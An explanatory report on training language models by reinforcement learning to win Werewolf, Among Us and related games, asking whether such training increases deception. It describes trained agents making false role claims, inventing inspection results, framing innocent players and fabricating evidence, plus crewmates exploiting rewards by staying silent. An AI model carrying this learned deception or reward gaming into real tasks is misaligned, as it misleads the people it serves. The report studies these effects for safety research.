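# Training language models by reinforcement learning to win social deduction games, and what it does to deception

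## What are social deduction games, and what does it mean to train a model to win one?

Social deduction games, or hidden-role games, are party and board games in which every player has a secret role and one team must work out who belongs to the other. In most of them, a small team whose members know each other plays against a larger team whose members know only their own roles. The small team (the hidden side in this report) wins by staying unidentified, and the larger team (the majority side) wins by finding it. The best-known example is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff created in 1986 while studying psychology at Moscow State University, and which many people now play as Werewolf.

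Since 2023, researchers have trained language models, programs that generate text one short piece at a time, to win these games. The games are appealing partly because players talk freely but the rules determine who won, so a computer can score the result without a human judge. They also raise a safety question, because a model on the hidden side wins largely by misleading the other players. Training it to win could amount to training it to deceive, and it might then deceive outside the game too.

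### A game of Werewolf and a game of Among Us

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a seven-player version of Werewolf with two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers. The Werewolves know each other, and everyone else knows only their own role. Each night the Werewolves choose a player to kill, the Seer picks a player and learns whether they are a Werewolf, and the Doctor guards one player (possibly itself) without knowing whom the Werewolves have chosen. In the morning all players learn who died, if anyone did. The survivors then speak once each in a fixed order and vote at the same time, and the player with the most votes is eliminated without revealing their role. The Werewolves win once there are as many of them as other survivors. The Villagers, Seer and Doctor win together once both Werewolves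 are out.

In one game that Xu and colleagues print in full, players 0 and 4 were the Werewolves. On the first night they killed player 1, a Villager, while the Seer inspected player 0 and learned that they were a Werewolf. The next morning, player 0 proposed that the group focus on finding the Seer and the Doctor, the players a Werewolf wants to locate. Player 4 posed as a Villager and agreed that everyone should share suspicions. The Doctor and the Seer both revealed their roles, the Seer named player 0, and the group voted player 0 out with three votes.

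That left one Werewolf, player 4, against four other players. That night player 4 killed another Villager, and the Seer wasted its inspection on the same victim. With four players remaining, player 4 accused nobody and called for a careful look at everyone's statements. The Doctor correctly pointed out that nobody had yet cleared player 3 or player 4. Player 3, a Villager, then voted with the Werewolf to remove the Doctor, and the Seer abstained. Player 4 killed the Seer that night, leaving one Werewolf and one Villager, so the Werewolves won.

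Among Us is a video game with the same structure and more physical evidence. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a text version in which players move around a small grid of rooms and see whoever is in the same room. Crewmates, the majority, have tasks to complete in certain rooms and see nothing around them while they work. The imposter can kill a crewmate in the same room but must then wait before killing again. When somebody reports a body, each survivor gets two turns to say a sentence, and then they all vote. The crewmates win by finishing every task or ejecting the imposter, and the imposter wins when the crewmates no longer outnumber it.

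In one of their sample games, the last three players alive were the imposter, Pink, and two crewmates, Orange and Purple. Purple had found Red's body. Pink said Orange was probably the imposter, Purple accused Pink, and Orange accused Purple. Orange then received two votes and Pink one, so Orange was removed and Pink won. Purple had accused Pink in both of its messages, the second time of killing Orange, who was still alive and taking part. The model playing these characters was small, at 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output), and much of its talk is confused in this way.

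Researchers also use several games related to these two. In Avalon, an Arthurian version of The Resistance, players vote on who goes on missions that hidden traitors can secretly sabotage. One Night Ultimate Werewolf has only one night and one vote, and actions during the night can swap role cards, so players may be wrong about which side they are on. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes Chameleon, in which all players but one know which of 16 words on a card is secret. The remaining player has to give a one-word clue that makes it seem they know the word too.

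The two sides use speech differently. A Werewolf who announces its role will normally lose the next vote, so the hidden side must at least make the others believe that its members are innocent. It can do this with few outright lies, as player 4 did. The majority side's knowledge is scattered among players who cannot yet trust each other, so it gains by pooling what they know. When Xu and colleagues made their agent return an empty string in every discussion, its win rate as a villager fell from 30% to 6%. Training the agent's choice of statements, as well as its votes and night actions, added four percentage points to its win rate as a Werewolf and two as a villager. They suggest that Werewolves gained more because they have to invent something convincing, while villagers can simply be honest. That explanation is sensible, but the difference between the two gains is smaller than the margins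 of error they report.

Honesty is not always best for the majority side either. A Seer who speaks up too early becomes the Werewolves' next victim. In an example from Xu and colleagues, their agent playing the Seer expresses regret over a death and urges everyone to watch for eager accusers, but doesn't mention that it had inspected the dead player. Sarkar and colleagues report that their trained crewmates went beyond withholding information and often made up evidence to get the real imposter ejected.

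### Training by reinforcement

Prompting can make a model play better by changing its instructions while leaving its parameters alone. He et al., for example, had GPT-5 write a strategy playbook for each game and gave it to a smaller model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead changes the model's parameters so that it imitates examples. For their examples, He et al. used only the winners' turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. The trained model talks more like a winner, but the procedure doesn't check whether any particular turn helped to win, or whether the same turn would work for the model being trained.

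In reinforcement learning the model plays, receives a score and changes accordingly. The basic object is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the policy is usually the language model itself. The situation is a stretch of text, h, containing the rules, the player's role, whatever it has observed and the discussion so far. An action, a, may be a vote, a move or a whole message. A message consists of tokens (words or parts of words), w₁, w₂ and so on, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it:

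π(a | h) = p(w₁ | h) × p(w₂ | h, w₁) × p(w₃ | h, w₁, w₂) × …

A rollout is one complete game played to produce training data. It ends with a reward, a number that training tries to maximize on average. The simplest kind is an outcome reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Some researchers add a persuasion reward, which depends on how a message changes other players' beliefs, replies or votes. An update then adjusts the model's parameters so that actions from rollouts that went better than expected become more probable and actions from the others less probable. The method used by He and colleagues, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each rollout against others from the same starting position.

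An outcome reward doesn't identify which sentence decided the game. After a win, the update makes everything the model said somewhat more likely, whether it was a false alibi, an honest remark or filler. Over many games, actions that tend to accompany wins become more likely relative to those that don't. Training can therefore make false alibis more common without any instruction to lie, provided they tend to accompany wins. If they get players caught, they become less common.

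Which strategies win also depends on the opponents. In self-play, copies of the same model play both sides, so as one side gets better at deceiving, the other practices detecting better deception. Sarkar et al. use an iterated form, training crewmates and imposters against earlier versions of each other. He et al. mostly train one player at a time against a fixed, larger model, and a policy trained that way may learn the habits of that one opponent.

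Left to itself, this process can wreck a model's language, since the reward depends on results and good English is only one way to get them. Training therefore usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting policy, the procedure looks for the policy π that makes the following average as large as possible:

E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ − λ Σ log( π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ) ) ]

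Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number at or slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The second sum grows when the trained policy gives high probability to actions that were unlikely under the starting policy. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets its weight. A message that has become twice as probable as at the start adds about 0.69λ to the penalty. When Sarkar and colleagues set the weight too low, all their models stopped using natural language after a few iterations and filled the discussions with random tokens. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a message is true, so a lie in ordinary English that the starting model might well have produced adds very little to it.

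### What counts as deception

*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) cites the traditional definition of lying as saying what you believe to be false, with the intention that the listener believe it. Whether language models believe or intend anything is disputed. Park and colleagues avoid that dispute by calling an AI system deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), also sets intentions aside and considers only whether a signal leads its receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the sender.

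Here, deception means inducing a belief that the speaker has reason to think false. A researcher can judge what a player has reason to think by checking the information available to it. A model playing a Werewolf has its role written in its prompt, so "I am a Villager" contradicts text it has just processed, whereas a Villager who accuses the wrong player has made a mistake. The labelling model used by He and colleagues applies this principle to players' speeches. It is given every player's role and private information, and it does not count a citizen's wrong accusation as a lie. Deception is harder to identify when a model may not recall what it was told. Sarkar and colleagues could not tell whether their players made unsupported claims because small models recall facts badly or for some deeper reason.

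Training may increase some kinds of deception and reduce others, so it helps to distinguish them. A known falsehood is a factual claim that the speaker has enough information to know is false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), a study of text-based Among Us, gives the example of an imposter who kills someone in Electrical and then claims to have been in Medbay the whole time. Framing is accusing a player whom the speaker knows to be innocent, as Pink did to Orange. It is often expressed as a suspicion, and other players cannot check what a speaker really suspects.

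Equivocation means misleading others by being vague, without stating a falsehood, as when an imposter admits to having been near Storage but "didn't really see what happened". Concealment means leaving out a fact that matters, as when the Seer doesn't mention its inspection. Because a vague answer nearly always leaves something out too, some studies count the two together, and "equivocation" here covers both when a study does not separate them. A single speech can also combine several kinds of deception. In Xu and colleagues' study, one Werewolf spoke last on a day when nobody had claimed to be the Seer. It claimed the role and said it had found that player 4, who was innocent, was a Werewolf.

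Vague speech is the hardest to classify. The remark about Storage is deceptive if an imposter who saw everything makes it, but a crewmate who saw nothing could say the same thing truthfully. Milkowski and Weninger add that models trained to be plausible, helpful and safe tend to hedge anyway, so they can use the same wording without any strategy.

A Werewolf's denial is deception even though everyone at the table has agreed to play, as in poker, and the rules leave the Werewolf no honest way to win. Players know that someone is lying, but the liar succeeds by giving them a false belief about who it is. Xu and colleagues warned their 160 human participants, in the consent form, that the AI players might make dishonest statements. This consent bears on whether the lie wrongs anybody, but it doesn't stop the listener from being deceived.

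The objection does count against inferring a dishonest disposition from deceptive play. By a dishonest disposition, I mean a tendency to mislead when the task doesn't call for it. A model playing a Werewolf is instructed to pursue the Werewolf's goal, and one that does this well may still be truthful when it helps someone with a tax form. Evidence of a dishonest disposition has to come from settings where no rule makes deception the way to succeed, and from comparing the same model before and after training.

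### Three questions to measure, and why win rates do not answer them

The frequency of deception is the share of a model's statements that are deceptive, whether or not anyone believes them. It has to be a share because a talkative model will make more deceptive statements simply by saying more. Comparisons also have to hold the role fixed, since a model that plays the imposter more often has more to hide. Labels are another source of error. When two people sorted 50 of Milkowski and Weninger's messages into kinds of deception, they agreed on 73% of them, so a shift of a few percentage points between kinds may mean little.

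Effectiveness is whether a deception misleads listeners, and which ones. Votes give a rough measure. Sarkar and colleagues' environment allows a finer one, because it records whom each living crewmate would vote for, both before the discussion and after every message, which shows how far each message moved the others. The same claim can mislead one listener and not another. In a Werewolf game that Xu and colleagues ran with six people and one AI player, a human Werewolf falsely claimed to be the Seer. The AI player, which was the Doctor, sided with the Werewolf in public and guarded the Werewolf that night. Two human Villagers heard the same claim and joined the real Seer in voting out the Werewolf's partner.

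The remaining question is whether training transfers, meaning that it changes behaviour in held-out games, which never appeared in training, or outside games altogether, for instance when an assistant has to sell a product with a known fault. Transfer is measured by comparing how frequent or effective the behaviour is in the new setting before and after training.

Research on these games mostly reports win rates, but a higher win rate doesn't answer any of the three questions. A hidden side can improve its play without any change in what it says. Xu and colleagues found that a language model without their trained policy leaned towards killing player 0 on the first night, a habit that an alert Doctor could exploit, while their trained agent spread its choice almost evenly. Luck and other players' errors also affect who wins. In the Werewolf game above, the Seer's abstention decided the last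 vote, because a vote against player 4 would have caused a tie, and the rules break ties at random.

Milkowski and Weninger tested the link between deception and winning in 1,100 games of Among Us between copies of Llama 3.2 that had no special training for the game. The number of imposters and the number of ejections predicted which side won, but the counts of falsehoods, concealments and equivocations did not. Those models may have been poor deceivers, so we can't assume the result holds for trained ones, but it does show that we can't infer how much models deceive from how often they win.

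The majority side can also score higher without getting much better at working out who is lying. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all their crewmates together, the crewmates sometimes learned to say nothing during discussions. The imposter was then the only one talking, and the crewmates voted for whoever had spoken. These crewmates won almost every game in the first round of self-play.

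## How did the first trained Werewolf agents learn what to say?

Computers played poker at a superhuman level before anyone trained a language model to play Werewolf. A poker program can compare the available actions one by one because a player's choices are to fold, call or raise. There are far too many options to do this in Werewolf, where players can say anything. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens.

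A prompted language model avoids this problem by writing a plausible message directly, but its choices follow fixed habits. In 2023, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work out the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors and then choose a move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own, and in this game it means playing each option a third of the time. The model explained this correctly in all 100 games but clearly favoured rock, so an opponent who always played paper would have beaten it over time.

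Similar habits hurt a prompted agent in Werewolf. As the Doctor on the first night, it protected another player 38% of the time, although the only player a Doctor knows to be innocent is itself. As a villager, it declined to vote 69% of the time when two players claimed to be the Seer, even though at least one of them had to be lying.

### Choosing among ready-made statements

Fine-tuning the language model would have taken a great deal of data and computing, so Xu and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a small network to choose among its suggestions. Before each action, the language model (GPT-3.5) first sorts the available information. Deaths, votes and the player's own night actions count as facts. The model also guesses each player's role, lists its evidence, and rates the player's reliability from 1 to 10. Statements from players rated above 6 count as potential truths, and the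 rest count as potential deceptions. Players whose role the model can't guess are rated 6 or lower, so their statements count as potential deceptions by default. The program drops any statement that the model never cites as evidence.

The model then proposes three actions. For a kill or a vote, it lists all three at once, but for a speech, the program prompts it three times, each time asking for something strategically different from its earlier suggestions. In one example from Xu and colleagues, player 4 is a Werewolf who thinks player 1 is probably the Seer. The first suggestion is to knowingly lie by claiming to be the Seer and announcing that player 1 is a Werewolf. The second is to hint that player 2 or player 3 might be a Werewolf, and the third is to say that it would rather listen for now.

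The trained network, or selector, picks one of the three suggestions. A standard embedding model turns the situation and each suggestion into lists of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The selector combines these lists with a coded record of roles, deaths and votes. The better a suggestion's numbers match those of the situation, the more likely the selector is to choose it. It can score any suggestion this way, so it doesn't need a fixed list of moves.

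The selector learned mainly from wins (+100) and losses (−100). To speed up learning, Xu and colleagues added smaller rewards for events during the game. For example, the Werewolves gained 5 points when the group voted out an innocent player and 1 point for each vote against an innocent player. None of the rewards depended on whether a statement was true, but with these two, a Werewolf gained points for talking villagers into a wrong vote even if it later lost the game.

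The other players in the training games were earlier versions of the selector and six prompted agents with set styles. The Werewolf styles were a quiet follower, an active contributor who posed as a villager, and an aggressive accuser. An agent trained by self-play alone was slightly weaker. It won 26% of games as a villager and 66% as a Werewolf against the full agent, which won 30% and 70% against copies of itself.

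Xu and colleagues then ran a seven-player tournament between their agent and four others, with 100 games for each pairing of a village team and a Werewolf team. Their agent had the highest win rate on both sides against every opponent. Three of the other agents used only prompting. The fourth also had a trained policy, but it chose from 13 fixed instructions such as "claim to be the Seer". When the group accused a Werewolf's partner, none of these instructions reliably made the Werewolf defend the partner, avoid the subject or join the accusation. Against Xu and colleagues' Werewolves, their own villagers won 30% of games, the agent with fixed instructions 27% and the best prompted agent 22%.

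The selector accounted for much of the gain. When the language model chose among its own three suggestions, the agent won 23% of games as a villager and 61% as a Werewolf. With only one suggestion it won 22% and 61%, so more options made almost no difference without a trained selector. Removing the deduction step as well lowered the win rates to 16% and 54%. The selector also helped language models it had not been trained with. It raised the average win rate of GPT-4 from 23% to 35%, and of LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model, from 14% to 19%.

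The experiments with people tested one player at a time, playing with either six copies of the trained agent or six humans. Each figure below is an average over 100 games.

| Player tested | Villager, with six trained agents | Werewolf, with six trained agents | Villager, with six humans | Werewolf, with six humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent | 25% | 61% | 29% | 54% |
| Trained agent | 30% | 70% | 36% | 67% |
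| Human | 28% | 67% | 38% | 66% |

The trained agent did about as well as the human participants, who were paid volunteers, did not need experience with the game, and knew which players were AI. In games with humans, the trained Werewolf's win rate was 13 percentage points higher than the prompted one's. This suggests that the selector helped it mislead people, but the reported margins of error are 6 and 8 points, and a Werewolf also wins through its kills and votes.

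Part of the improvement came from avoiding clumsy lies. The prompts required a Werewolf to reason as a Werewolf and then speak as a villager in the same reply, and it sometimes revealed its role. It could also forget an earlier lie, for instance claiming to be the Doctor one day and saying the next that it had no information from the night. Xu and colleagues report that both mistakes became less common once the selector could pick a better suggestion.

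### Choosing whether to be honest

Xu and colleagues' selector had no separate category for deceptive statements. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy to choose directly between honest and deceptive tactics in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, the variant with card swaps. Before each speech, a language model writes down its beliefs about everyone's role. The policy then picks a tactic, and the language model writes a speech to fit it. The six tactics are honest and deceptive versions of giving evidence, accusing someone and defending someone. A speech is honest if it agrees with what the speaker knows or believes.

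Jin and colleagues first analysed a version small enough to solve on paper, with two Werewolves and a Robber. At night the Robber may swap cards with one of the others, which puts the Robber on the Werewolf side and that player on the village side. After the discussion, each Werewolf gives some probability α to the Robber's not having swapped at all. In the equilibria they describe, where α lies between ¼ and ½, the Robber's expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win) is

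U = 1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²)

This equals −1 when α is ¼, 0.25 when α is ⅓ and 1 when α is ½. The formula doesn't include what the Robber actually did, so whether or not a swap happened, the Robber does best by persuading the Werewolves that there is exactly a 50% chance it did. But the analysis takes the Werewolves' beliefs as given and doesn't cover how a careful listener should treat a Robber with such a clear motive. The Robber's best result with discussion is 1, the same as its equilibrium result when nobody is allowed to talk.

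For the full game, playing enough new games through a language model would have been too slow, so Jin and colleagues trained the policy on records. GPT-4 played 120 five-player games, choosing a tactic for each of 1,800 speeches, and the training data credited every choice in a won game with +1 and every choice in a lost game with −1. The method, conservative Q-learning, learns an estimate Q(s, z) of the result to expect after choosing tactic z in situation s. The records don't show what would have happened after a tactic that GPT-4 didn't try, and an ordinary estimate can be far too optimistic about it. The method therefore adds this term to the quantity that training minimizes:

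ρ [ log Σ exp Q(s, z) − Q(s, z*) ]

The sum runs over all six tactics, z* is the tactic GPT-4 chose, and ρ sets the weight of the term. Reducing the term lowers the estimates for the other five tactics relative to the estimate for z*.

These records also show how often GPT-4 deceived without being trained for the game. It chose a deceptive tactic for 75% of its speeches as a Werewolf, compared with about 2% as a Villager or Seer. The rates were 23% for the Robber and 11% for the Insomniac. Jin and colleagues explain that both roles get to look at their card again, so they may discover that they have become Werewolves. GPT-4 deceived mostly when its role gave it a reason to, and its rate as a Werewolf was already high enough that training had limited room to raise it. The breakdown covers only GPT-4's games, so it doesn't show whether the trained policy deceived more or less.

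Their tests used a different language model, Gemini, and 30 games per comparison. In the easier of two prepared set-ups, a village team using the trained policy beat prompted Werewolves in 50% of games, compared with 23% for a prompted village team. The policy helped Werewolves less. A prompted village team won 27% of games against trained Werewolves, slightly more than against prompted ones. A trained village team won 40% against trained Werewolves, ten points fewer than against prompted ones, but that is a difference of only three games. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Werewolves had less to gain because the rules already favour them.

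They also tested one player at a time in a random role, with Gemini playing everyone else. The player with the trained policy won 70% of games. A player whose language model chose its own tactic won 62%, one that used no tactics won 40%, and one that used random tactics won 37%. Most of the gain over using no tactics came from having the model choose a tactic before speaking, and the rest came from reinforcement learning.

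The policy chose deceptive tactics for the village side too. In one example, a Seer had inspected player 4 and found the Robber. The policy chose a deceptive accusation, and the Seer made up a story, telling the group that player 2 seemed to be lying about its role and might have checked player 5.

### Reducing talk to a few strategies

A selector can't choose a move that the language model never suggests. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), whose team included several of the selector's designers, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors plus two extra moves, Spock and lizard. The best strategy is to play all five equally often. If the language model suggests only three of them, an opponent can exploit the player even if the selector balances those three perfectly. The paper's alternative, latent space policy optimization (LSPO), changes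 the language model as well, by repeating three steps.

The first step groups statements into strategies. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, plays 1,000 games against itself, proposing three messages at each turn and sending one at random. An embedding model turns the messages into lists of numbers, and the k-means algorithm uses these to group similar messages into a fixed number of clusters, each of which counts as one strategy. The first round has three strategies for the Werewolf and two for every other role. The result is a simplified version of Werewolf in which a speaker chooses a strategy from a short list instead of writing a sentence.

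The second step solves the reduced game by counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the family of methods behind several strong poker programs. CFR plays the game repeatedly and tracks how much better each action would have done than the player's current mix of actions. This difference, added up over all rounds so far, is the action's regret:

Rₜ(a) = Rₜ₋₁(a) + u(a) − u(σ)

Here u(σ) is the player's expected result when everybody follows the current strategies σ, and u(a) is the expected result if the player takes action a at this point and nothing else changes. The method is "counterfactual" because it weights these results by how likely the game would be to reach this point if the player were trying to reach it. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Suppose a Werewolf's current mix of actions is worth 0.2, while claiming to be the Seer would be worth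 0.5, defending its partner 0.3 and posing as a villager 0.1. If the regrets start at zero, they become 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. In the next round, the Werewolf claims to be the Seer 75% of the time, defends its partner 25% of the time and never poses as a villager.

In a two-player game with strictly opposed interests, the average of these strategies is proven to approach a Nash equilibrium. The proof does not cover a game with seven players, and Xu, Gu and colleagues estimated the regrets with a neural network because the game is too large to search completely. Their solution may be strong, but it is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

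The third step makes the language model's messages follow the solution. The training data are pairs of messages from the same turn, and the preferred one belongs to the cluster that did better in the reduced game. Xu, Gu and colleagues say they prefer lower regret. By the formula above, a strategy worth using more often has higher regret, so they presumably mean the loss from choosing it. The model then learns by direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference fine-tuning. For a message y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. DPO minimizes

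−log σ( β [ r(preferred) − r(rejected) ] )

where σ now stands for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred message gains probability relative to the rejected one. The fine-tuned model then plays new games, and the process starts again with one more cluster for each role.

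In the first of three rounds, most of the Werewolf's statements hid its role or presented it as a villager, a smaller group claimed it was the Seer or the Doctor, and some gave it away by accident. These confessions later disappeared. New clusters of statements included false Seer claims backed by invented inspection results, and speeches that defended a partner while casting suspicion on someone else. The Seer began by keeping quiet or revealing what it knew. It later learned to protect players it had cleared without revealing its role, and by the last round it asked all villagers to vote together against a suspect.

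The number of strategies grows partly because the method adds a cluster each round. The content of the new clusters is better evidence that the Werewolf's lies became more elaborate, although Xu, Gu and colleagues don't report how often it used each one. Over successive rounds, the agent's win rate against the third-round agent rose from 54% to 63% and then 73% as a Werewolf, and from 18% to 23% and then 27% as a villager. Two more rounds raised these rates only slightly, to 76% and 30%. The 2023 selector won 69% and 25% against the same opponent, so the newer agent's advantage over it is well within the margins of error of about ten points.

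### Marking single turns as good or bad

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged each turn separately to avoid crediting every speech in a won game. Their nine-player game included three Werewolves, a Seer, a Guard who protects players and a Witch who can save one player and poison another.

Ye and colleagues first trained their model, MaKTO, to imitate people. Seventeen experienced players recorded 331 games and wrote down the reasons for their actions, speeches and votes. The team fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, the larger with 72 billion parameters, on these games, explanations of players' jargon and strategy guides. The guides include advice on how a Werewolf can impersonate the Seer and mislead villagers, so the model was trained on instructions for lying before it was rewarded for it.

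The model then played games alongside a varied set of models, including GPT-4o, Claude and other fine-tuned models. An earlier model had developed rigid habits through self-play. It did well when exactly two players claimed to be the Seer, but much worse when only one did or when more than three did.

Ye and colleagues marked turns as desirable or unacceptable in three ways. Fixed rules covered most night actions and votes. For example, it was desirable for a Werewolf to attack a player with a special role and unacceptable to attack nobody. They judged speeches by the vote that followed, assuming that a player who was voted out had probably spoken badly. They were stricter with the Seer and the Witch, whose speeches they marked as unacceptable if most villagers then voted against them. Finally, a strong model such as GPT-4o checked whether speeches matched the events of the game and whether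 they contained contradictions.

Under the vote rule, a Werewolf's speech counts as bad if it lies and the group votes it out, but so does the honest speech of a villager whom nobody believed. The consistency check is meant to reduce made-up facts and muddled reasoning. It can discourage some falsehoods, such as a claim about a vote that never took place, but the training material encourages Werewolves to bluff about their roles.

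The marks feed into Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. DPO needs two responses to the same situation, but a game usually supplies only one, because play moves on after each speech. KTO can learn from single examples. With r(y), σ and β as in DPO, the standard loss is

λ₊ [ 1 − σ( β ( r(y) − z ) ) ] for a desirable turn, and

λ₋ [ 1 − σ( β ( z − r(y) ) ) ] for an unacceptable one.

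Here z is the model's average drift from its starting point, and λ₊ and λ₋ set how much desirable and unacceptable examples count. Training makes desirable turns more likely than the general drift would, and unacceptable turns less likely. Once a turn's probability has moved far in the right direction, moving it further barely reduces the loss.

In 100-game matches, with each model playing each side 50 times, MaKTO beat GPT-4o in 65% of games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 62%. Its average win rate was 61%, including the 50% it scored against itself. Against models trained only to imitate the human data, it won 58% of games when the opponent was the same size and 51% when the opponent had 14 billion parameters. Much of its advantage over GPT-4o therefore came from imitation, and 100 games per match are too few to be sure how much KTO added.

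Ye and colleagues also tested MaKTO against 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. When MaKTO controlled a whole team, it won 5 of 10 games as the villagers and 7 of 10 as the Werewolves. These results are only a rough guide because so few games were played. Winning 7 of 10 is compatible with a true win rate from about 35% to 93%. In another 30 games with mixed teams of humans and models, MaKTO won 62% of its games, while the human players averaged 54%.

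After these games, each person judged whether every other player was a human or an AI. They were right about GPT-4o 77% of the time and about MaKTO 49%, roughly what guessing would give. They were right about the imitation-only model 53% of the time, so most of the drop from GPT-4o also came from copying human players. The test shows that MaKTO talked and voted like a person, but it doesn't measure whether people believed its lies.

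### What a selector can change and what fine-tuning can change

These designs could affect deception differently. A selector can only raise the frequency of lies that the language model already proposes. Suppose that each of the model's three suggestions contains a known falsehood with probability p, independently of the others. An agent that picks at random lies with probability p. A selector that chooses a lie whenever one is available lies with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 27% when p is 10%, 88% when p is 50% and zero when p is zero. Real suggestions are not independent, because the prompts ask for different ones, but the selector still can't choose a lie that the model hasn't proposed.

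The tactic policy for One Night Ultimate Werewolf is less limited because it gives the language model an instruction. When instructed to present deceptive evidence, the model writes a lie that it might not have suggested unprompted. Neither design changes the language model itself, so without the selector or the policy, it will behave on other tasks exactly as it did before training.

In *DVM*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2025) built a Werewolf agent and trained the parts that guess roles and choose actions, but not the part that writes speeches. They rewarded results close to a target win rate. The agent won more often when they set a higher target, though its win rate didn't match the targets exactly.

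Fine-tuning changes what the model suggests, so it can introduce lies that the model rarely or never proposed before, such as the invented inspection results in LSPO's later rounds. The model could then carry the habit of lying into other tasks. MaKTO's training also changes the model, but it combines rewards with human examples of bluffing, so either could cause an increase in lying. Training the whole model only on wins and losses would test the reward's effect more clearly.

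## How can a model be rewarded for being persuasive?

A game's final result carries little information about any one sentence in it. In Sarkar and colleagues' version of Among Us, the text that one player reads and writes during a game often runs to tens of thousands of tokens, but the game produces only a single win or loss. A crewmate can vote for the imposter and still lose because the others voted differently, or vote for an innocent player and win because enough of the others voted correctly. If a certain kind of message raised the crewmates' chance of winning from 50% to 55%, it would take about 800 games with the message and 800 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

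A persuasion reward gives feedback much sooner than a reward for winning. The designer picks something listeners do shortly after a message, such as naming a suspect, replying or voting, and scores the message by how far it moves them towards a target outcome. The target can be a true belief, such as who the imposter is, or whatever helps the speaker.

### Rewarding crewmates for exposing the imposter

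Sarkar and colleagues trained their models in games with four crewmates and one imposter, on maps of three, four or six rooms. At each step a player reads a line of text about its surroundings and chooses from a list of legal moves. In discussions it can write any message of up to 20 tokens. All the players run on RWKV, a language model that carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, so the compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the game.

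The training signal comes from the survey of voting intentions taken before the discussion and after every message. The survey records the probability each living crewmate gives each answer, and it doesn't affect the game.

A message can't earn a meaningful score from listeners who ignore or misunderstand it, so the crewmates also have to learn to listen. The program knows who the imposter is, and at every survey it calculates a listening loss for each crewmate:

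ℓ = −log π(q | h)

Here q is a vote for the real imposter and h is everything the crewmate has observed and heard. A crewmate that gives the real imposter a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.61, and one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22. Supervised learning lowers this loss, using the imposter's identity from the game as the label. This training alone raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20% to 62%. A 7-billion-parameter model reached only 65%, so the team used the smaller one.

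The speaking reward comes from the same survey. Let B be the sum, over all living crewmates k, of the probability that each would vote for the real imposter. A crewmate's reward for a message is the change in B:

B = Σₖ π(q | hₖ)  and  s = B(after) − B(before)

Suppose Red is the imposter and has killed Purple, leaving Blue, Green and Yellow as the living crewmates. Before Blue speaks, they would vote for Red with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, so their sum, B, is 0.75. Blue then says it saw Red leaving the room where the body lay. The probabilities rise to 0.35, 0.55 and 0.45, B becomes 1.35, and Blue earns the increase of 0.60. A win is worth 1 and the speaking reward has a weight of 1, so Blue earns 60% as much for this statement as for winning the game. If Blue had instead accused Green in good faith and B had fallen to 0.50, Blue would have lost 0.25.

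For a crewmate, the main part of the training makes this average as large as possible:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + λₛ sₜ ) − λₗ Σ ℓₜ − λ Σ log( π(aₜ | hₜ) / π₀(aₜ | hₜ) ) ]

The first sum combines the game's own rewards, rₜ, with the speaking rewards. The second is the listening loss, with a weight of 3. The third, with a weight of 0.05, keeps the messages in English by penalizing drift from the starting model. Another term trains the model to predict its next observation. Without it, the crewmates tended to write movement commands during discussions. One crewmate in every game also kept a fixed policy that had learned only to listen, so the others had to persuade a player who couldn't join them in a private code, such as staying silent to expose the imposter.

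Sarkar and colleagues train imposters with the same reward for winning but reverse the sign of their speaking reward. An imposter whose message lowers B from 1.35 to 0.75 earns 0.60.

### What the crewmates learned

Sarkar and colleagues tested which parts of the training mattered by comparing versions of the model with and without them on a four-room map. The untrained model and an untrained 7-billion-parameter model each won fewer than 20% of their games. Reinforcement learning from the game's rewards alone did significantly better than either, but it didn't make crewmates better at identifying imposters, and they voted for every player with equal probability. Even a model that could already identify imposters quickly lost that ability when trained this way.

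The full method won twice as often as reinforcement learning alone, and more than three times as often as the larger untrained model. Most of the gain over reinforcement learning alone came from adding the listening loss, and the speaking reward added a little more. Sarkar and colleagues explain that the models already shared their suspicions without being rewarded for it, and crewmates who had learned to interpret those messages could benefit from them.

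The untrained model's messages were often unfocused role-play. After training, crewmates often accused the imposter directly or at least named it, and some gave evidence, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" when the body was in that room.

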